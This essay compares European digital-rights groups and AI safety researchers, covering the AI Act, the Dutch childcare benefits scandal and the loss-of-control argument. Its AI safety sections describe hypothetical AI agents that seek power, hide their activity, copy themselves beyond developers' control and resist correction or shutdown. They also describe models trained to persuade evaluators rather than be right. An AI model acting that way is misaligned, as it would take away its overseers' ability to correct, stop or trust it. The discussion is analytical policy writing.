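# Why European digital-rights groups and AI safety researchers talk past each other

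## The two communities and how they fell out

Digital-rights groups and AI safety researchers both want governments to restrain AI companies, yet in Europe each side often dismisses the other, though views vary within both. Digital-rights groups are civil-society organisations and communities that defend privacy, free expression, equality and users' control over technology. They argue mostly from the fundamental rights that the EU Charter guarantees. AI safety researchers study how to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and a number of policy groups draw on their work. The researchers most fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

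### Digital-rights groups

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association founded in 1981, works chiefly by taking systems apart and publishing how they fail. It did this in 2006 with voting computers and in 2011 with spyware that German police had put on suspects' machines. Its April 2025 declaration, *Incompatibility of membership*, repeats the club's old motto, "use public data, protect private data", and applies it to companies and governments as well. In it, the members also admit they were wrong to once assume that understanding machines would be enough to make a better world.

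The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) has campaigned since 2001 for free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. It intervened on the European Commission's side in the antitrust case against Microsoft, and it wants public bodies to publish the code that taxpayers fund. It holds that people who can't inspect or alter a program don't control the computer it runs on.

Privacy campaigners rely more on courts and legislation. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, who founded the organisation noyb in 2017, brought the complaints that led the EU's highest court to strike down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than 60 organisations, counts noyb, the CCC and the FSFE among its members. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a long campaign against "chat control", a draft EU law that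 would have required messaging services to scan private messages for child abuse material. A German petition against it gathered over 363,000 signatures in a few days, and in late 2025 the Council, where the member states sit, ruled out mandatory mass scanning. EDRi gives its own network much of the credit for the Council's change of position, though that is an advocate's view. In Switzerland, a member organisation sued the intelligence service over its monitoring of cross-border internet traffic and won, although the service has five years to comply.

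AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that is not on EDRi's membership list, asks who is accountable for decisions about people that software makes or prepares. In 2018 it helped collect thousands of individual credit reports to examine how Germany's largest credit-scoring company rates consumers. Its newer work includes tests of chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that the chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably cover regional candidates.

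So all four kinds of group had spent years fighting identifiable opponents, usually a ministry, a police force or a large company, over software that already existed.

### AI safety researchers

The AI safety community began with concern about a hypothetical technology, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. In the early 2000s the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it could destroy humanity unless its makers gave it the right aims. Two small institutes worked on the problem: Yudkowsky's in California, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky started in 2009.

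Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, later supplied AI safety research with staff and money. Many of its members also hold some form of longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy, or even the most, weight to effects on the far future. These ideas reached German readers early. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper for a foundation of effective altruists, argued that AI risks deserve very serious attention even if their probability is low. One of its co-authors, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

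The subject then moved from the forums into companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all employ people who work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Governments followed in 2023, when Britain set up an AI Safety Institute. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about extinction from AI, and a year later the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a leading voice on AI safety, to chair a working group on its rules for general-purpose AI. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites both events in a critical review of the assumptions behind existential risk.

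Europe's AI safety organisations are smaller and younger than its digital-rights groups. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, has a policy office in Brussels. The Future Society and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain also work on EU rules, while the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris combines research, teaching and policy advice. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests. In *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, its German branch demands an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely. That puts PauseAI at odds with many alignment researchers, who work for the companies it wants to stop.

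### Early contacts at the hacker congress

Every December the CCC holds the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of several days on technology and society. The congress covered dangerous machines before it covered AI safety. *Here Be Electric Dragons* (Lorenz, 2009), a lecture at the 26th congress, discussed machines that run without constant human supervision. Its example was a crossbow fixed to a clockwork in a busy marketplace, which would be dangerous without any intelligence. The remedies it proposed included an oath for developers and financial instruments that would put a price on the remaining risk.

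The AI safety version arrived three years later. At the 29th congress (29C3) Oliver Habryka, who later led the team that runs LessWrong, gave a lightning talk of a few minutes on "unfriendly AI". The phrase reverses Yudkowsky's "friendly AI", which an early 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* defines as a hypothetical general intelligence with a positive effect on humanity. The talk's reception is known only second-hand, from a LessWrong thread of December 2014, *Suggestions for 31C3 (Chaos Communication Congress)*. The person who started the thread had met Habryka, who spoke of "very mixed feedback".

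The same author had looked through the programme of the 31st congress for a talk on existential risk from AI, found none, and asked at the last minute for slides or a flyer to bring along. A reader replied that the organisers were unlikely to give a full slot to someone unqualified, but that a speaker from MIRI or the Oxford institute would probably get in through the ordinary call for papers. The lack of such a talk in 2014 is therefore weak evidence of hostility, since it may be that nobody suitable had applied.

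Superintelligence did come up on stage in 2017, as satire. In *34C3*, Beuth describes the author Marc-Uwe Kling imagining a committee of bureaucrats who must decide whether to switch on an AI far superior to themselves. They switch it on because they have already paid for it, a joke that Beuth took as a warning.

In the summer of 2023 the two communities shared a venue in Berlin. *Berlin AI Alignment Open Meetup April 2023* (2023) lists a restaurant as the venue for a monthly meetup on AI alignment, but the July and August notices gave the address of the local Chaos Computer Club. GuyP, one of the organisers, opened the July meeting to anyone interested, with no preparation required. By October the group was meeting in a co-working space. Two people had registered on the effective altruists' forum for each of the summer meetings, though the organisers also advertised elsewhere and told people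 who were unsure to just show up. The notices show that the club lent its rooms, but they don't show whether any of its members joined the discussion.

### The pause letter and the replies

By then the quarrel had become public. On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, certification, and watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, a list that many digital-rights campaigners could have drafted.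 It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the social and environmental costs of large language models. The citation was badly received. Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, had lost her job as co-head of AI ethics at Google, partly because of the paper, according to Fortune (2023). Now an institute whose major donors included Musk's foundation was using the paper to support a warning about "powerful digital minds".

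Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the recommendations and pointed out that they had proposed some of them first, including watermarking, but they found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, blames the people and corporations that deploy automated systems for the harm. It asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

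In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work FLI's letter also cited, fits neither camp. She had argued that present-day AI could already worsen existential risks such as nuclear war and climate change, without reaching human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that citing someone claims their support for a single sentence only, and that short-term and long-term risks both deserve to be taken seriously. This is a fair defence of the citations, but it did little to satisfy people who felt that FLI had used their authority to support priorities they reject.

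The critics so far were academics in North America, but the criticism soon spread to Europe. In *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, the Swedish writer Per Axbom said the letter was in many ways "a letter of misdirection". The German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org ran *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with the philosopher Émile Torres, who had once written for FLI. Torres traced the worry about superintelligence to longtermism and warned that people who count trillions of possible future lives will come to see poverty or climate change as trivial.

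Then, on 30 May, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics who already suspected that talk of extinction suited the industry took those names as confirmation. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker of DAIR called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

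### Why the camps hardened

The fullest account of why the argument over the letter lasted is *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), which labels the stereotyped camps Ethics and Alignment. An earlier version, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), called the dispute a "nascent, identity-based conflict". Both camps had old grievances. People in the Ethics camp had seen colleagues lose jobs for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now advertise their work on alignment, and had heard their concerns dismissed as "pet issues". People in the Alignment camp complained that they were mocked rather than argued with. Its advocates in Europe had felt ignored even before the letter. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, complains that academics in the EU apparently disregard the topic altogether.

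Bristow and colleagues add that the two communities come from different disciplines and in many cases had never seriously engaged with each other. The thin record of contact at the hacker congress fits that well. They also find that both camps support many of the same policies, and that one root of the conflict is a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts that chance near zero will find it hard to believe that the other side is sincere.

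The distance grew in later European writing. Rainer Rehak, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation (2024), the journal of a computer scientists' organisation that belongs to EDRi, expects neither salvation by a good AI nor extinction by an evil one. Loi and his co-authors at AlgorithmWatch are more conciliatory about the subject, though harsher about the people involved. They take long-term risks seriously and grant that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist calculation dominates.

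Some of the distance comes from misdescription. Participants at the CCC's December 2025 congress organised a workshop, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology*, and wrote in their announcement that "doomers" welcome human extinction. A few transhumanist writers do, but the nickname usually refers to people who campaign to prevent it, such as those in PauseAI. The announcement reflects the views of the workshop's organisers, not those of the CCC.

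That caution applies to nearly all the evidence here, which consists of published positions. Bristow and colleagues worked from articles, open letters and social-media posts, and a position paper records what an organisation was willing to sign. None of this is a survey of European digital-rights groups, so it cannot show how many have considered existential risk and rejected it, and how many are busy with more immediate work, such as fighting a data-retention law.

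### The AI Act

Both sides have since brought their demands to the same law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring and some kinds of biometric surveillance, and places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or support the police. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Their providers must document them and adopt a policy on copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable or most widely used models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing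 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the high-risk duties and loosen data-protection rules. EDRi had already rallied over 130 organisations against the plan when a draft leaked.

Because the law covers their concerns in separate chapters, the two sides could lobby on it for long stretches without having to read each other's. EDRi and its members worked for years on the bans and the high-risk rules, and they say the Commission adopted much of their advice in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited systems. AI safety groups concentrated on the chapter about general-purpose models, which Bengio's working group also dealt with.

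## The digital-rights case: AI as a question of power and law

The groups that worked on the AI Act's bans and high-risk rules share an argument that predates chatbots. The organisations that build and use technology have their own interests. A tax office wants to recover money, and an employer wants fewer applications to read. Who gets hurt depends on who holds the data, owns the infrastructure and makes the decisions, because the people affected can rarely see what happened to them, let alone contest it. Law has curbed this kind of power before, as Schrems's court victories suggest, and so has software that its users can inspect and change. The groups therefore judge an AI system by who uses it, on whom, and who is accountable for the result.

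The system's capability plays a small part in this. Loi and colleagues direct AlgorithmWatch's attention to "imbalances of power between corporations, governments, and affected communities", and they object to describing superintelligence as inevitable because that treats a political choice about what to build as a forecast. People can hold this position without believing that AI will stay weak, since a far better model in the hands of the same ministry would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

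### Three principles

The argument draws on three principles that campaigners defended long before applying them to AI. One is informational self-determination, which comes from German constitutional law. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and held that people may, in principle, decide who learns what about them and for what purpose. The judges reasoned that citizens who can't tell what the authorities know about them may stay away from a demonstration or a local campaign, which harms democracy as well as the individual.

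The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a practical counterpart, data minimisation, which requires anyone processing personal data to use only what the stated purpose requires. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that a public body's intrusion must be proportionate to its purpose and that there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. Large language models fit badly with these rules because their developers collect text about millions of people before anyone can say what the model will be for, and can't easily remove one person's data afterwards. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error.

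Free-software advocates argue that every user should have four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to change it and to share it. If a public authority's scoring system were free software, an outsider could read the code to see which facts about a person raise the score. Machine learning complicates this, because a trained model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training, and the code that runs the model explains little. Many advocates therefore want the parameters and training data published too.

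The four freedoms of free software belong only to people who have a copy of the program. When a ministry scores a benefits claimant on its own computers, the claimant has no copy and so doesn't have those freedoms.

The principle of equality before automated decisions protects that claimant. The EU Charter forbids discrimination, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. Deleting a column marked "ethnicity" from an AI system's data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because postcode correlates with ethnicity and can act as a proxy for it. The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, since an authority can put an official at the end of the process and say that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about Germany's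 largest credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state refunds part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles up afterwards, so a mistake on a form can turn into a debt. In 2013 the tax office began to score applications with a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs from official documents. The developers built it by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with those they had judged incorrect. The model gave each new application points on several dozen weighted risk factors and added them up to produce a risk score. The tax office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official,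 with no information about why they had scored high, and suspended the parents' payments during the review.

One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the finance minister explained that earlier inspections had suggested this factor, and conceded that it lacked a proper, objective justification. A model trained on past checks can reproduce the suspicions that guided them.

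Officials' subsequent actions caused much of the damage. A missing signature was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything it had paid a parent. If it had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The office also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost. Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

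The model was therefore only one part of the scandal, and Amnesty International calls it a "small but important" one. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the wrongful accusations to 2004–2019, but the regulator established the model's use of nationality only for March 2016 to October 2018. The published totals do not separate parents the model selected from those officials picked by hand. The evidence does not support the claim that an algorithm ruined tens of thousands of families.

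The totals are still large. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) runs the redress scheme, and its *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) counts 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. Dutch News reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though that figure doesn't show how many would have stayed with their families if the tax office had behaved properly.

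#### Who answered for it

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax office. The data protection authority imposed two fines, both of which moved money from one part of the state to another. The first, in November 2021, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three practices: the nationality factor, the searches for organised fraud by nationality, and keeping records of second nationalities that the tax office didn't need. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), those records covered 1.4 million people in May 2018, four years after the office should have deleted them. The second fine, in 2022, was €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist with 270,000 names, which the regulator's chairman, quoted by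 the Associated Press (2022), called an unprecedented violation of those people's rights.

This record weakens the claim that law is a proven remedy. Dutch data protection law was in force throughout. The regulator received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017, but it did not issue a fine until three years after the tax office had removed nationality from the model. Amnesty concluded that the law had to apply earlier and reach further. It asked for compulsory human rights assessments before a public body uses such a system, a public register of algorithms, and a ban on nationality data in risk scores for fraud and crime.

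#### What the victims got

The state promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, and by the end of 2025 it had paid that to 43,301 people. The average award was about €40,400. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament, puts the cost of the whole operation at about €6.9 billion by then, of which these basic payments made up €1.7 billion. Courts had ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

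The scheme may also have compensated people who weren't victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without good reason. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the state had counted parents as victims if it couldn't show that it had written to them before stopping their benefits, and officials had warned early on that records of many such letters existed. The responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejected the report in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, and that a parent could be a victim on several grounds at once. She also refused to reassess the files because doing so would unsettle the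 parents and cause delay, so the number of mistaken payments is unknown.

More than 20,000 parents have claimed compensation for further damage, and the government aims to finish paying by the end of 2027. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of all the child removals would not go ahead for now.

#### The idea of risk that such cases leave behind

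People who have spent years on a case like this base their picture of AI risk on it. The technology was mediocre, and a more accurate model would not have helped a parent who lost everything over a signature. Having a human in the loop protected nobody, because the system gave that person no explanation to check. Those who suffered most had low incomes or foreign backgrounds, and it took them years to find out what had happened. *Xenophobic Machines* has a section headed "Out of control" about public authorities whose algorithms nobody can explain. AI safety researchers use nearly the same words for something quite different.

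Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva also presented the findings to EDRi's readers in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, and Amnesty then looked for similar systems elsewhere. In Denmark, according to Fortune (2024), it found a welfare algorithm that uses nationality, among other things, to pick out people who may have moved abroad while still drawing benefits. In nine out of ten cases that officials opened because of the algorithm, the person investigated had committed no fraud. That doesn't prove the algorithm is worse than random checks, which might find even less fraud.

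### AlgorithmWatch's programme and the 2021 statement

Loi and colleagues describe AlgorithmWatch's alternative as "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led". Putting rights first means that a large benefit to many people can't simply outweigh a violation of one person's basic rights. For the same reason, Loi and colleagues distrust calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by the number of people in future generations. Participation means that people help to judge the systems that affect them. The organisation's evidence comes from its chatbot tests and from investigative journalism on the spread of data centres, the working conditions of people who train AI, and algorithmic discrimination.

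Digital-rights groups' main practical tool is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a system, an authority or company identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect, works out which of their rights are at stake, and publishes the result. AlgorithmWatch develops assessment methods that compare risks systematically and include outside views and a statement of the method's limits. In 2013, such an assessment would have required the Dutch tax office to justify in writing the use of citizenship in its model.

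*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) centres on the same demand. EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and eight other groups drafted it in response to the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, and 114 civil society organisations signed it. The signatories objected that the proposal put nearly all the duties on the companies that develop AI, although much of the risk depends on who uses a system and where. They wanted every user of a high-risk system to assess its impact beforehand and register each deployment in a public database. They also wanted affected people to have a right to an explanation and a legal remedy, and public-interest organisations to have a right to complain on their behalf.

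The statement's list of bans went well beyond the Commission's. It covered anyone's use of facial recognition or other remote biometric identification in public places, live or from recordings, as well as emotion recognition, crime prediction and the risk-profiling of migrants. The signatories also wanted lawmakers to be able to extend the list as technology develops. Their remaining goals were accessibility for disabled people, disclosure of energy use and emissions, better-staffed regulators, and limits on the power of industry-dominated standards bodies.

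AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115 signatories, although its text gives the number as 114. The Chaos Computer Club is among them. Neither noyb nor the FSFE signed separately, though their network, EDRi, did. The Future of Life Institute also signed, sixteen months before it published its letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Parliament and the member states adopted parts of this. The final Act requires impact assessments from public bodies and from a few private users, such as banks that score borrowers. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and lets anyone complain to a regulator. The bans came out narrower. Emotion recognition is illegal only at work and in education, and police may still use live facial recognition in certain cases. When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, EDRi judged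 that the law had "not lived up to its potential".

### Open the models, ban the uses, or refuse the build-out

The 2021 signatories agreed on a list of demands, but they did not necessarily agree on what AI is for. The FSFE wants AI released under free licences, so that others can check it for discrimination and build on it without depending on a large company. A free licence lets anyone run a program for any purpose, including purposes that other digital-rights groups want to outlaw, so a licence that excluded the police would not be free. Free-software advocates can still support a law against police uses of the software, but they find it harder to support a ban on making or distributing it.

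Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for such a ban. In 2021 Amnesty objected to particular features of the Dutch model, such as its secrecy and its use of nationality. It now wants governments to stop all risk profiling of people in policing, social security and migration, whether the system uses AI or simple rules, and even if a human makes the final decision. It also wants authorities to stop the development, production and sale of these systems.

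Amnesty gives two reasons. The first is that risk profiling reproduces past discrimination, because data about who broke the rules reflects whom the authorities chose to check. The second is that the data needed to predict fraud or crime well "does not and will never exist". The discrimination argument is stronger. The claim that such data will never exist is a bold forecast about technology, and the digital-rights community distrusts forecasts. If either argument is right, though, an impact assessment is of little use here, because no improvement would make the system acceptable.

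Other groups object to AI at an earlier stage, when companies build the infrastructure. The French organisation La Quadrature du Net helped launch Hiatus, a coalition to resist the mass deployment of AI, in February 2025, and has called for a moratorium on large data centres. The 2021 statement had asked only that companies disclose how much energy their systems use. Opening the models would not meet the objections of people who want the data centres stopped, because open models need electricity and water too. Their demand for a moratorium comes closest to what PauseAI wants, though for different reasons.

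### Acting before the harm

A sceptic might say that the digital-rights method works too late. Campaigners find an injustice, document it, sue and then change the law, and the Dutch case shows how long that takes. Victims of a benefits scandal can at least receive money and an apology afterwards. But if some AI systems could do irreparable damage, a movement that waits for documented victims would have no way to prevent it.

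This describes the groups' court cases better than their political work. A ban applies before anyone has been harmed, and several of their campaigns aimed to stop a technology before it became common. EDRi reports that Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by eighty organisations against biometric mass surveillance, won a European Parliament vote in June 2023 to prohibit most public uses of it. The final law was weaker. Impact assessments are also designed to take place before deployment. Loi and colleagues state a long-term aim, that today's decisions should "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives".

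The reply works for dangers that someone can describe in advance as a particular authority using a system for a particular purpose on particular people. It works less well for a model without a fixed purpose. An impact assessment begins when an organisation says what it wants a system for, and by then a developer has already trained the model and perhaps released it. The 2021 signatories had little reason to think about this, since the Commission's proposal contained no chapter on general-purpose models, and their statement doesn't ask for one. They did argue that nobody can fully determine a system's risk in advance, because it depends on the context of use. That is a good reason to examine each deployment, but doing so offers no protection if the model itself is dangerous before anyone deploys it.

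## The AI safety case: systems that people may be unable to control

Officials could have switched off the Dutch tax office's model at any time. AI safety researchers worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In the central version of the argument, a company builds a system in good faith and nobody misuses it, but the system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, and they find out too late to undo it.

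Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out this argument in six premises for Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The first is that by 2070 it will become feasible to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that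 this outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so a reader who rejects any of them can reject the conclusion.

### From training to catastrophe

The argument begins with how companies make models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a network of simple units, with parameters that set the strengths of the connections between them. Developers feed it text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output misses the training target. The developers choose the data and the target but not the parameters. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it matters more because researchers can't yet reliably determine a model's aims from its parameters before release.

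Training can therefore produce aims that differ from the intended ones. ("Aim" here means a result that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards, and does not imply consciousness.) One cause is that the training target only approximates what the developers want. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make more of the answers right. The other cause is that a system can learn the wrong aim even when the target is sound. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin.

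Such mistakes are not enough to establish the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that a system which values green tea slightly too highly would also count as misaligned. Many of the striking examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models have learned a great deal about what people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which gave the right moral reasons for refusing.

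This test shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one. Alignment researchers worry about cases the test doesn't cover, such as what the same model would do halfway through a long task if cutting corners raised its score. Still, the argument would fail here if models that understood human values reliably acted on them.

A mistaken aim becomes dangerous, the argument continues, because many different aims give a system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A robot, for example, can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. A theorem published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines, gives the idea a mathematical form. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or enter one of two rooms with several things in them. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything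 else at 2 or less, it will shut down. If the 3 is swapped with the value of something in one of the rooms, it will enter that room instead. Because there is only one shutdown state and there are several things in the rooms, rearranging the values in this way favours staying on more often than shutting down, and in that sense most goals favour staying on.

Thorstad replies that training doesn't produce goals at random. If someone shuffled all his values, he might come to prefer robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, but that possibility doesn't make him likely to rob one. An agent also won't necessarily do whatever would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. The argument requires systems that pursue power so strongly, and give people's interests so little weight, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

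*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the claim. Power does help with a very wide range of goals, but without knowing an agent's goals it is often impossible to tell which of its options gives it more power, so the claim may predict little about its behaviour. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so this part of the argument is weakest for present systems and strongest for superintelligence. It also depends on the claim about mistaken aims, since a system that cared enough about people would have a reason to leave them in charge.

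Engineers normally fix a product after it fails. Carlsmith thinks this might not work for AI, which he contrasts with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI agent, a system that uses software and websites to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, could resist being fixed. It might hide what it was doing or copy itself to servers its developers don't control, and people would struggle to stop it if it were better than them at programming and persuasion. Correction could still work if faults appeared while systems were too weak to resist, or if weaker, trusted AI systems could monitor stronger ones. Researchers are working on both. Carlsmith also concedes that the popular comparison of humans facing AI to chimpanzees facing humans is "far from airtight". People decide how to build and train AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

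The last step in the argument is that competition may lead companies and states to deploy dangerous systems. An agent with access to cloud computers or a power grid has many more opportunities to do harm than a customer-service chatbot. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut back on safeguards, which take time and money, because they expect early adoption to bring a lasting advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that competing states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. This step would be false if the danger were so obvious that nobody wanted the systems, or if laws or agreements restrained the competitors. Digital-rights groups should find it the easiest step to accept, because their own case rests on the same suspicion of companies and governments.

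### What experts agree on and dispute

The International AI Safety Report is a shared scientific assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated advisers. The report reserves "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Others use the term more loosely. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) describes a November 2026 lawsuit concerning 80 "loss-of-control incidents".

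Bengio and colleagues write that people would lose control of AI systems only if the systems were able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability harmfully, and were deployed in a way that gave them the opportunity. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that models showed early signs of the necessary capabilities, but not enough to make loss of control possible. Agents have improved quickly since then. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

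The first edition of the report, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second left these out to focus on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities, and referred readers to a new UN panel for the broader concerns. The division of labour is reasonable, but a privacy campaigner who opens the second edition, the field's most authoritative document, will find little about privacy.

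The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers both kinds of harm. Its 40 members reported in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

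### Misuse by people

An AI system that does what its user wants can also cause a catastrophe if the user intends to cause one. This risk doesn't depend on the contested claims about systems with mistaken aims. The main fear is biological weapons. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still protects the public.

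The evidence is firmer in cybersecurity, because criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in attacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and it is unclear which side will gain more. The argument for catastrophe would fail if defenders kept pace with attackers, or if AI models remained unable to do the hard part of an attack.

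### Losing influence gradually

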